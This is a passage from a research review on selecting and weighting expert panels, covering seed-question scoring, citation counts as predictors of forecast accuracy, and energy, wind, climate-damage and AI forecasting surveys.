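- Seed-question weights gave more influence to people who did well on between 8 and 55 seed questions.
- Equal weights gave everyone the same influence.

They then scored the combined answers on the seed questions for statistical accuracy and informativeness. As in the WHO study of food safety, each expert gave a middle estimate and a 90 per cent range for every question. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate and the top, and one above the range.

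Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least as far from the expected 1, 9, 9 and 1 as the observed ones. The distance is 2N Σ s ln(s / p), where N is the number of questions, s is the observed share of true answers in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share. The probability comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, scores 0.006 with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4.

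Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are. Someone who says that a reading lies between zero and a million will rarely be wrong, but does not help a decision-maker. The combined score is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Statistical accuracy affects the score more because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while informativeness differs much less. When experts are weighted by their answers to seed questions, those whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off that gives the panel the highest combined score.

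| Panel | Citation weights | Seed-question weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.0005 | 0.169 | 0.015 |
| Radiation doses inside the body | 0.043 | 0.644 | 0.058 |
| Soil and plants | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Animals in the food chain | 0.285 | 0.840 | 0.199 |
| Fallout in rain | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.002 |
| Fallout in dry weather | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.0003 |
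| Spread through the air | 0.124 | 0.382 | 0.064 |

Seed-question weights had the best combined score in all seven panels. Cooke and colleagues write that citation weights beat equal weights in four panels, but their table of combined scores shows five. The discrepancy probably comes from the panel on soil and plants, where citation weights were only slightly ahead and all three methods failed.

Citations were an erratic guide to panelists' scores. Excluding the soil and plants panel, where two people tied as most cited, the most cited panelist had the best combined score in three of six panels. Chance would have produced about one match. But in the panel on doses inside the body, the most cited panelist had the worst score. In the early health effects panel, weighting by citations gave far worse statistical accuracy than equal weights did (0.002 against 0.092).

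Cooke and colleagues also removed the experts whom nobody else on the panel had cited, which is closer to how organisers use a publication ranking. In the early health effects panel, the one uncited expert had the best combined score of the seven. Removing this person lowered the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted panel from 0.092 to 0.035, and that of the seed-weighted panel from 0.389 to 0.021. In the panel on fallout in rain, removing three uncited experts raised accuracy from 0.003 to 0.050 with equal weights but lowered it from 0.256 to 0.170 with seed weights. In the other two panels they tried, accuracy with equal weights fell in one and did not change in the other. They conclude that these data do not support using citations to nominate experts.

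Seed-question weights had an unfair advantage in these comparisons, because the questions that set the weights were also used to score the panel. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the seed questions from 13 studies in half and used each half to set weights for a test on the other half, which made 26 tests. Seed-question weights beat equal weights in 20 of them. If the methods were equally good, 20 or more wins would occur about 0.5 per cent of the time. Cooke gives 0.12 per cent, the probability of 21 or more. The tests come in pairs that share experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than either figure suggests.

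One of the critics, Robert Clemen, removed seed questions one at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and predicted the missing question. Seed-question weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about a fifth of the time. Cooke argues that the procedure is biased against seed-question weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the panel has to answer it. This is plausible with only ten seed questions, but it doesn't show how large the bias was. Seed-question weights probably do better than equal weights on new questions, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

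### Citation counts and forecasts of experiments

*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* tested whether the h-index, a standard citation measure, predicts forecasting accuracy. Cancer researchers forecast whether six published experiments would succeed when other laboratories repeated them. On average, they gave a 75 per cent probability that a repeat would again be statistically significant, but all five repeats with reported results failed. Researchers with a higher h-index made more accurate forecasts. Because every reported repeat failed, however, the most accurate forecasters were the most pessimistic, so the test could not show whether people with a high h-index were better at telling sound experiments from unsound ones.

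*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested a larger group of experts on more varied outcomes. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys as fast as they could for ten minutes. Each got one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different rewards or encouragement, such as a payment per 100 points or a donation to charity. The researchers showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results of three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

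Citations, academic rank and field did not correlate with accuracy. In their earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Pope report that the least cited third of the academics was the most accurate. In a simple analysis, more citations went with significantly larger errors, but the link was no longer significant once they accounted for rank and field. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better. DellaVigna and Pope found no sign that famous researchers answered the survey faster or less carefully.

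Averaging the forecasts improved accuracy much more than picking prominent people would have. A single expert's forecast was off by 169 points on average, compared with 114 for the average of five randomly drawn experts, 99 for the average of 20, and 93 for the average of all 208. The average of all 208 was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. On this task, an organiser would have done better to ask five ordinary professors than one famous one.

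### Publications on the topic itself

Total citations reflect general fame, but organisers usually count papers on the panel's subject. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of social scientists, tested whether such papers predict accuracy. Teams forecast monthly figures for 12 features of American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast a year from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six months of that year with more recent data.

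Teams were significantly more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, but this explained only 0.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy, below the level the Forecasting Collaborative treats as more than negligible. Having taken part in earlier forecasting competitions explained slightly more, at 1 per cent. In UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, the lead researchers credit "publication track record on a topic" with greater accuracy, but the quotation leaves out how small the effect was.

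DellaVigna and Pope tested whether academics predicted the results of a version of the key-pressing task more accurately if they had written a paper on its subject, such as charitable giving. They did not, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5 per cent of the average error.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same across many more studies. They used the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own results. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

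Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, surveyed 127 economics professors and about 6,200 members of the public in Germany in 2020. Both groups predicted what share of Germans would want to raise spending on schools if they were told nothing about current spending, if they were shown the figure, and if they could click a link to see it. This table compares the professors with the 1,024 members of the public who had no extra help with the task.

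| Condition | Actual share | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Spending figure shown | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Spending figure behind a link | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors were closer every time, although they too underestimated support. The researchers told a separate group of about 1,000 people that 78 per cent had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before, but that group's average forecast for the first condition was still only 53 per cent. Professors who specialised in education economics made nearly the same forecasts as the other professors. This is weak evidence about specialisation, because only about ten of the 127 professors had published in that field.

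Knowledge of the subject mattered much more in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024). The researchers studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research, and the 16,636 scores that assessors gave them. (The paper also gives the number of scores as 6,636, but that is too few, because each proposal went to at least two assessors.) They used a language model to measure how closely the text of each proposal resembled the text of an assessor's earlier papers. They classed the closest quarter of pairings of assessor and proposal as expert assessments, so the same person could be an expert on one proposal and not on another.

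They then compared the scores with the publications and citations the funded projects had produced at least five years later. Projects that an expert scored one step worse on a five-step scale had on average 20 per cent fewer publications and 63 per cent fewer citations. Scores from other assessors did not predict the results. Assessors who had published in Science or Nature, two of the most prestigious journals, had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no better at predicting results.

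However, the experts' errors were larger on average, because they were too generous when they gave top scores. An assessor can rank proposals correctly and still score each one badly. If two proposals are placed in the best and second-best fifths but end up in the third and fourth, the order is right but both scores are off by two steps. The experts' low scores were more accurate than other assessors' low scores. This suggests that close specialists on a panel can be good at spotting weak ideas in their own subject but may overrate the promising ones.

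These results rely on publications and citations, which are an imperfect measure of whether research succeeded. Only 17 per cent of the proposals got funding, so Franzoni and colleagues had to correct statistically for missing outcomes. The foundation also matched assessors to proposals, and specialists may have received the ones whose success was easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) registers an experiment that avoids this last problem by randomly assigning reviewers to proposals close to or far from their own work. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gives mid-March 2026 as the experiment's expected end date.

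### Experts against outsiders, and experts against each other

Four of these projects compared experts with people outside academic research and also compared the experts with one another.

| Research team | Experts and outsiders | Differences among experts |
|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Pope | Academics made smaller errors than undergraduates, business students and online workers | No gain from citations, rank or field |
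| Forecasting Collaborative | Social scientists beat the public on 4 of 12 topics | Tiny gain from publications on the topic |
| DellaVigna and Vivalt | Academics were slightly more accurate | No gain from expertise in the field |
| Grewenig and colleagues | Professors were much closer than the public | No gain from specialisation |

Training and general knowledge of research seem to help, at least in forecasting the size of an effect. But the academics who forecast the key-pressing task had no advantage when DellaVigna and Pope scored people on ranking the versions. The online workers guessed too low overall, but their average forecasts ranked the versions more accurately than the academics' did (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83). Experts may therefore be less useful to an organiser who needs to know which of several policies will work best than to one who needs to know how well each will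 work.

A correlation can also be weak among experts because they differ little in knowledge. Suppose that knowledge and accuracy correlate at r = 0.5 in the whole population, and that the standard deviation of knowledge in a panel of well-qualified people is 40 per cent of the population's (u = 0.4). The correlation in the panel is then ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²), or about 0.22. Organisers would need about 150 panelists to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In a panel of seven, like several of the nuclear panels, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant.

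This explanation fits the nuclear panels, whose members had all qualified partly through their publications. It fits the six workshops less well, because they included novices as well as people with hundreds of publications. Small numbers are the bigger problem there. Neither explanation works for the key-pressing forecasts, which came from 208 academics with widely different citation counts and a further 147 doctoral students, who did as well as the professors. For that task, the benefit of expertise seems to level off before the end of a doctorate.

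How panel members are selected can also hide the value of publications. If an organiser accepts candidates who have either many publications or long practical experience, those with few publications will mostly be very experienced. Their experience can make them as accurate as the well-published members, so the panel's data may show no benefit from publishing even if, among equally experienced people, those with more publications are more accurate. The key-pressing forecasts may have had a similar problem, because most of the academics came from conference programmes and invitation lists, and little-cited people on such lists may have been unusually promising.

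The task probably matters as well. Assessing a medical proposal requires knowing whether the method can work and what other laboratories have tried, which may be why closeness to the topic helped there. Forecasting how online workers respond to a bonus takes less specialised knowledge. Few of the tests concern technical questions like those that water engineers or climate scientists answer, so the results from economics and psychology may not apply to such questions.

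### Whether seed questions resemble the real ones

Where standing is a poor guide to accuracy, organisers can test candidates instead. Cooke and colleagues state that this assumes an expert's performance on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, indicates how the expert will do on the questions that matter. Organisers can check this assumption only if they learn the answers to the questions that matter, and they usually ask experts because nobody has those answers.

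Some evidence supports the assumption that people who are accurate on one set of questions will be accurate on another. DellaVigna and Pope used the forecast for one version of the key-pressing task to predict accuracy on the others. Non-experts whose forecast was 100 points more accurate had errors about 30 points smaller on the other versions, but among academics the difference was only 9 points. The test therefore helped least with academics, the kind of people organisers usually invite. The versions also resembled one another far more than most seed questions resemble a panel's real questions. In the societal forecasts, teams that were accurate in the first tournament tended to be accurate in the second in 11 of 12 topics, but only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was among the winners of the second. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study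 well tended to forecast others well, and they now recommend giving more weight to predictions from more accurate people.

Seed questions match the real ones better in some subjects than in others. The seed questions for WHO's food-safety experts included European infection figures, but the experts' real task covered regions with far less data. Someone who follows European statistics closely could do well on the seed questions without knowing much about those regions. Burgman and colleagues advise organisers to use the kinds of questions the panel will have to answer, with data from earlier cases, other places or results not yet published.

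Suitable seed questions are not always available. The nuclear project did not use them for its panel on countermeasures, such as moving people away, because the answers depended too much on the location. It also lacked the time and money to write them for a panel that had to answer 505 questions about radioactive material on the ground. Scores based on few seed questions are unstable. Cooke reports that removing one of ten seed questions often changes the seed-weighted panel's statistical accuracy by a factor of two or three.

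### Advice for trials in rare diseases

Seed questions are especially hard to write for rare diseases, where few facts are certain. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) advise doctors who plan trials with very few patients. In one trial, a conventional design needed 513 patients but the team expected to recruit 40, so it asked specialists what they expected and combined their estimates with the trial data.

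Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing specialists by criteria such as years in practice, number of patients treated and publications on the topic. They warn that these can be poor guides to good judgement, and cite the workshop article's claim about publications and experience, which goes further than that article's data. Their practical conclusion does not depend on that claim. They treat publications and experience as ways to find people who know the disease, and do not suggest that the person with the most papers will be the most accurate.

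The guide recommends 10 to 20 specialists, who answer privately, discuss anonymous charts of the group's answers and then answer again, much as the workshop participants did. It does not recommend testing them on seed questions. Jiang and colleagues advise comparing the specialists' combined estimate with the trial's results once these are available, and giving it less weight in the analysis if the two conflict. Organisers who also kept each specialist's separate answers could score them at that point and use the scores when choosing the next panel.

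## Whether the mix of experts changes the answer

Organisers usually can't score a panel because nobody knows the answers yet, but they can compare how different kinds of experts answer the same question. If academics and practitioners give similar answers, a publication ranking that leaves out practitioners has little effect on the result. If they disagree, whoever drew up the candidate list has partly determined the result. The comparison seldom shows which group is right.

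### Energy costs and employers

Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts from universities, companies and public bodies estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies: nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from plant matter, and the capture of carbon dioxide from power stations. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a best case with a 10 per cent chance that the cost would be lower, and a worst case with a 10 per cent chance that it would be higher.

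The 16 research teams had used different units and assumptions, so Nemet and colleagues converted everything into 2010 dollars per kilowatt-hour, with building costs spread over the energy a plant produces. The teams had also asked about costs under different levels of public research funding, which Nemet and colleagues sorted into low, middle and high. Low meant roughly current policy, but high meant twice the current budget in some surveys and ten times in another, so Nemet and colleagues repeated the analysis with the actual dollar amounts.

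Even then, costs were comparable only within one technology, because the solar figures covered the full cost and the nuclear figures covered only construction. To compare confidence across all five technologies, the researchers divided the difference between each expert's worst and best cases by the middle estimate. An expert who estimates 6, 8 and 12 cents has a range of (12 − 6) / 8 = 0.75. They then used a regression to separate the effect of an expert's employer from those of technology, region, funding level and survey method.

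Academics gave ranges about 12 per cent wider than company experts did, so a range of 0.75 from a company expert would correspond to 0.84 from an academic. Public-sector experts also gave wider ranges than company experts, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. European experts' ranges were 12 per cent narrower than American ones, mostly because of biofuels. The survey method mattered more than any of these, as experts who answered in person gave ranges 33 per cent wider than those who answered online or by post.

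The wider ranges were probably better in this case because experts tend to be overconfident, though wider ranges are not always better. Nemet and colleagues still advise against filling a panel with American academics to get wider ranges. Company experts may be more confident because they know what it takes to bring a technology to market.

The difference between academics' and company experts' cost estimates depended on the technology. Academics gave lower best-case costs for nuclear power and carbon capture, higher ones for biofuels, and about the same for solar power. An earlier analysis of nuclear power alone, *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013), found that public-sector experts expected costs 14 per cent higher than academics did, and industry experts 32 per cent higher.

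An organiser who recruits only academics would therefore get a noticeably lower estimate for nuclear power and much the same estimate for solar. Because nobody can tell in advance whether the mix will matter, Nemet and colleagues recommend always using a mixed panel. Their evidence on how confident experts are in their nuclear estimates is harder to use because they contradict themselves. They write that nuclear experts account for most of the extra uncertainty outside industry, but later that nuclear academics were less uncertain than industry experts.

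### Leading wind experts and everyone else

In 2015, a team led by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked wind-power specialists how the cost of wind electricity would change. The middle estimates of the 163 who answered were that costs would fall by 24 to 30 per cent by 2030 and by 35 to 41 per cent by 2050 (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). The team repeated the survey in 2020 and described both in Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

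The team built its list through professional contacts, recommendations and snowball sampling. The researchers and outside specialists also picked some people as "leading experts" over several rounds of discussion. This let the team compare a small, hand-picked panel with a large, more loosely chosen one.

| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from everyone | 163 (34% of those invited) | 140 (22%) |
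| Answers from leading experts | 22 (52%) | 55 (30%) |
| Leading experts' forecasts | Larger cost falls than the rest expected | No significant difference |

The leading experts of 2015 seem to have been right to expect larger cost reductions. By 2019 the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by 28 to 36 per cent, and that of offshore wind by 28 to 49 per cent. Most of the panel had not expected such falls that soon, even in their low-cost scenario. When Wiser and colleagues scored the forecasts, the leading experts did better on offshore wind but not on onshore wind, where people with broad knowledge of the whole industry or of several regions did better. The type of organisation someone worked for made no difference to accuracy.

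The most accurate people were also the most optimistic about costs. Because costs fell faster than almost anyone expected, any optimist would have scored well, much as pessimists did among the cancer researchers who forecast experiments that failed. We can't tell from the survey whether the leading experts knew more or were just more hopeful. Their views no longer stood out in 2020, when the team invited 184 leading experts, compared with about 42 in 2015. The larger group may have been too broad to differ much from the rest.

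The date of the survey mattered far more than the choice of panelists. Experts in 2015 and 2020 expected similar percentage falls in cost, but the 2020 group started from much lower current costs, so its middle estimates for 2050 were 43 per cent lower for onshore wind and 54 per cent lower for ordinary offshore wind. An organiser with a limited budget might do better to repeat a survey than to refine the panel for a single one.

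### Climate damage in two disciplines

The economist William Nordhaus found much larger differences between groups. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic harm from global warming. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the individual answers of the 18 who completed this part of the interview. If the world warmed by 3°C by 2090, the natural scientists expected it to lose an average of 13.0 per cent of its output, the environmental economists 6.6 per cent, and the other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists, 1.5 per cent. The average of all 18 was 3.6 per cent.

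The groups were very small. The natural scientists' average matches the average of only two respondents' answers, 5 and 21 per cent. The environmental economists' average matches that of three answers, 1.5, 1.9 and 16.3 per cent, two of which were close to the mainstream economists' answers. Inviting one different person could have changed either average a great deal.

Part of the disagreement was probably about what counts as damage. Experts who expected heavy losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which leave out things like the loss of species. A natural scientist and an economist could therefore agree about what would happen to a forest and still give different percentages for the damage.

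Nordhaus later used the answers in his own model of the climate and the economy, but left out the three highest and three lowest estimates. Statisticians often trim data like this so that a few extreme answers don't dominate. Trimming lowered the average from 3.6 to about 1.8 per cent and, as Roughgarden and Schneider point out, removed every natural scientist. Even a rule based only on the size of the estimates can exclude a discipline if its members all answer at the same end of the scale.

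The choice of group also affected policy advice. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' middle estimates into the model, the resulting carbon tax was about six times as high as under Nordhaus's original assumptions.

### What a ton of carbon dioxide costs

Robert Pindyck, another economist, drew a much larger panel from Web of Science, a citation database. He used it in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018) to estimate the harm that each ton of carbon dioxide does, which governments use to judge climate policies. He searched ten years of publications on climate change and kept the most cited tenth in each research area and year. He then shortened the author lists in areas where papers have many authors, so that these areas would not dominate the panel. He considered counting experience in government climate policy as expertise but decided against it, because people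 can have that experience without scientific knowledge.

Pindyck emailed 6,833 authors in spring 2016. About 1,000 (14.6 per cent) responded, and about 600 gave usable answers. They estimated how likely climate change was to reduce world output in 50 years by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. They also estimated how fast emissions would grow without new policies, and how far that growth would have to slow to rule out a loss of 20 per cent or more. Pindyck divided the value of avoiding such a loss by the tons of emissions people would have to cut. In his worked example, a benefit of 89 trillion dollars and a cut of 1.1 trillion tons give 81 dollars per ton.

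He calculated a figure for each person and averaged the results, which gave 174 dollars a ton for economists and 316 for climate scientists. He also calculated one figure for each group by fitting a single probability curve to all its members' answers. He tried three standard curves, which differ in how much probability they give to extreme losses.

| Method | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
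| One figure per person, then averaged | $174 | $316 |
| One curve per group: gamma | $149 | $200 |
| One curve per group: lognormal | $262 | $260 |
| One curve per group: Fréchet | $348 | $270 |

The climate scientists' figure is much higher than the economists' in the first row, but lower with the Fréchet curve. All three curves fitted the answers about equally well. The often-repeated finding that climate scientists' answers imply a higher cost than economists' therefore depends on how the analyst combines the answers.

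Pindyck got a bigger change by selecting experts on confidence. The curves gave 209 to 295 dollars for everyone, but 108 to 138 dollars for those who rated their confidence in their own probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. Excluding more of the extreme answers as well lowered the range to 67 to 86 dollars. Pindyck concludes that the right figure is nearer 80 or nearer 200 depending on whom one regards as an expert, and leaves that judgment to the reader. Both are well above the roughly 40 dollars the American government was using, so the choice of experts changed the size of the estimate but not the conclusion that the official figure was too low.

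Filtering experts by confidence is risky. Among the social scientists who forecast one another's experiments, those who were more confident were less accurate. That may not hold for climate damage, but nobody has shown that confident people judge it better.

### Four professions forecasting AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, asks its members every month for forecasts about artificial intelligence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from four groups: computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers.

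The organisers wanted prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and prominence means something different in each group. They looked for the most cited AI scientists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy experts at a range of non-governmental organisations. They also put the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters.

In the first three surveys, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions didn't predict their views well. For example, a quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be under 10 per cent.

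Experts and the public differed more. The median expert forecast that AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

The agreement between professions did not make the forecasts accurate. In the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. Prominent people in all four professions probably read much of the same research and news, so they can make the same mistake. Adding another profession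 to a panel reduces error only if its members know something the others don't.

### Weighting the groups

When groups disagree, the organisers have to decide how much each should count. For example, if 40 academics all answer 20 and ten practitioners all answer 40, the average of the 50 answers is (40 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 50 = 24. If the organisers instead give the two groups equal weight, the average is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30, because each practitioner then counts four times as much as each academic.

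Other rules are just as easy to defend. For example, if the field employs 1,000 academics and 4,000 practitioners, the organisers could weight the two groups one to four.

| Rule | Academics' share of the weight | Result | Whom the result speaks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every panelist counts the same | 80% | 24 | The people who took part |
| Every group counts the same | 50% | 30 | Two kinds of expertise with an equal say |
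| Groups count by their size in the field | 20% | 36 | Everyone who works in the field |

The choice of weights determines whom the panel represents. A simple average weights each group of experts by how many of its members accepted the invitation. If the aim is a correct answer rather than a fair picture of opinion, the weights should depend on who is likely to be right. Seed questions can help estimate that, unlike a head count.

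The median of the invented panel is 20, the same as it would be without the practitioners. It would still be 20 if every practitioner had answered 400. The wind surveys and the AI panel both report medians, which protect a result against a few wild answers or misread questions. But a minority group can disagree strongly without affecting the headline figure, so organisers who report medians should also give one for each group.

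Shifting weight from one group to another changes the average by the weight shifted times the gap between the groups. In the invented panel, cutting the academics' share from 80 to 50 per cent changes it by 0.3 × 20 = 6. The gaps on the AI panel are small, so any reasonable weights give similar results. Nordhaus's data have large gaps, and weighting his three groups equally would raise the expected loss from 3.6 to 7.0 per cent, but two natural scientists would carry a third of the weight.

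With groups that small, publishing each group's answer separately is probably better than combining them. Roughgarden and Schneider mention researchers who recommend this whenever groups seem to start from different basic assumptions, because the average of two incompatible views may be a view nobody holds. In the invented panel, for example, no one answered 24 or 30. Policymakers who need a single number may still average the published figures themselves, but they will know what they are averaging.

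### Who declines

In a simple average, each group's weight depends on how many of its members accept. Suppose the organisers of the invented panel had asked 80 academics and 80 practitioners, and 40 academics but only 10 practitioners had accepted. Weighting the groups equally would correct this imbalance, but not any difference between the practitioners who accepted and those who declined. If the 70 who declined would all have answered 25, the average for all 80 practitioners would be (10 × 40 + 70 × 25) / 80, or about 27. With the academics' average still at 20, the equally weighted average for everyone invited would be about 23.4. The panel's simple average of 24 is much closer to that than its equally weighted average of 30.

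Differences of this kind may have affected Pindyck's survey. At most 9 per cent of his invitees came from the list of business and economics authors, but 31 per cent of those who gave usable answers described themselves mainly as economists. Some economists publish in environmental journals, which explains part of the gap. Economists may also have been more willing to answer, or less likely to give unusable answers, because the questions used ideas such as the discount rate, which measures how much less a future cost counts than a present one. Pindyck suspects that people with strong views were more likely to respond, and that some may have exaggerated the danger to influence the result.

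He could not check, because he had promised strict confidentiality and kept nothing that could identify anyone. Wiser and colleagues also kept individual answers private but published the names and employers of everyone who took part, so readers can see who is missing from the wind survey. Organisers can also compare the people who declined with those who accepted on facts they already have, such as employer, country and number of publications.

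In the 2020 wind survey, 30 per cent of the leading experts answered, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Steinert and Ruggeri found the reverse for highly cited scholars. The wind team and its advisers had picked the leading experts personally, and people may be more willing to help someone who knows their work. If so, nomination gets a higher response rate than a database search, whether or not it finds people who know more.

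The length and form of a survey also affect who takes part. Nemet and colleagues acknowledge that experts willing to make time for an in-person interview may already take a broader view of what could happen. The wide ranges in those interviews may therefore come partly from who agreed to take part.

### Practitioners' interests and academics' interests

Practitioners often have money or a career at stake in the answer. Of the 140 people in the 2020 wind survey, 86 worked for developers, manufacturers or other private companies in the wind business. *Advocacy Group Survey Results Laud Viability of Wind Power*, an opinion piece on the website Science 2.0, dismisses Wiser's respondents as "wind energy evangelists" and compares the exercise to a political poll designed to get a particular answer. Wiser and colleagues themselves list advocacy as a bias that could make wind experts too optimistic.

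So far the error has gone the other way. Costs fell faster than the experts predicted in 2015, so an organiser who had discounted the panel's optimism would have made the forecast worse. Cheap finance and materials, which the team had told the experts to ignore, explain only a little of the difference for onshore wind. Industry staff were no less accurate than academics. Interests may still have affected the forecasts, because a disinterested panel might have been even more cautious.

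In the nuclear estimates, industry experts expected higher costs than academics did, even though people who sell reactors have an obvious reason to make them look cheap. The industry experts may have known more about delays and overspending. They may also have had a reason to give high figures, such as hoping for larger subsidies. It is often hard to tell whether an interest raises or lowers an expert's estimate, so organisers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

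Academics have interests too. The energy surveys asked what technologies would cost if governments spent more on research, and university researchers would receive some of that money. Someone whose laboratory depends on nuclear research grants has a reason to say that more funding would make reactors cheaper. Academics also have reputations to protect. The two researchers on EPA's air pollution panel who had to judge their own studies would have found it awkward to call the results unreliable.

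Researchers have a stake in the theories and methods they work on, though it is less visible than a salary from a turbine manufacturer. A publication ranking tends to select people with such a stake, because those with the most papers on a theory or method usually have the most at stake in it. Excluding practitioners for their interests therefore leaves a panel whose interests are more alike, with nobody to argue against them.

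Organisers can ask everyone to declare interests, as WHO did before it set up its food-safety panels, and exclude only people with a direct stake in the result. They can also publish the answers by type of employer, so that readers can see whether people with a shared interest answered differently. A difference may come from knowledge instead of interest, as it may have for nuclear power. Asking panelists to explain their estimates helps to separate the two, because other people can check a claim such as one about construction delays.
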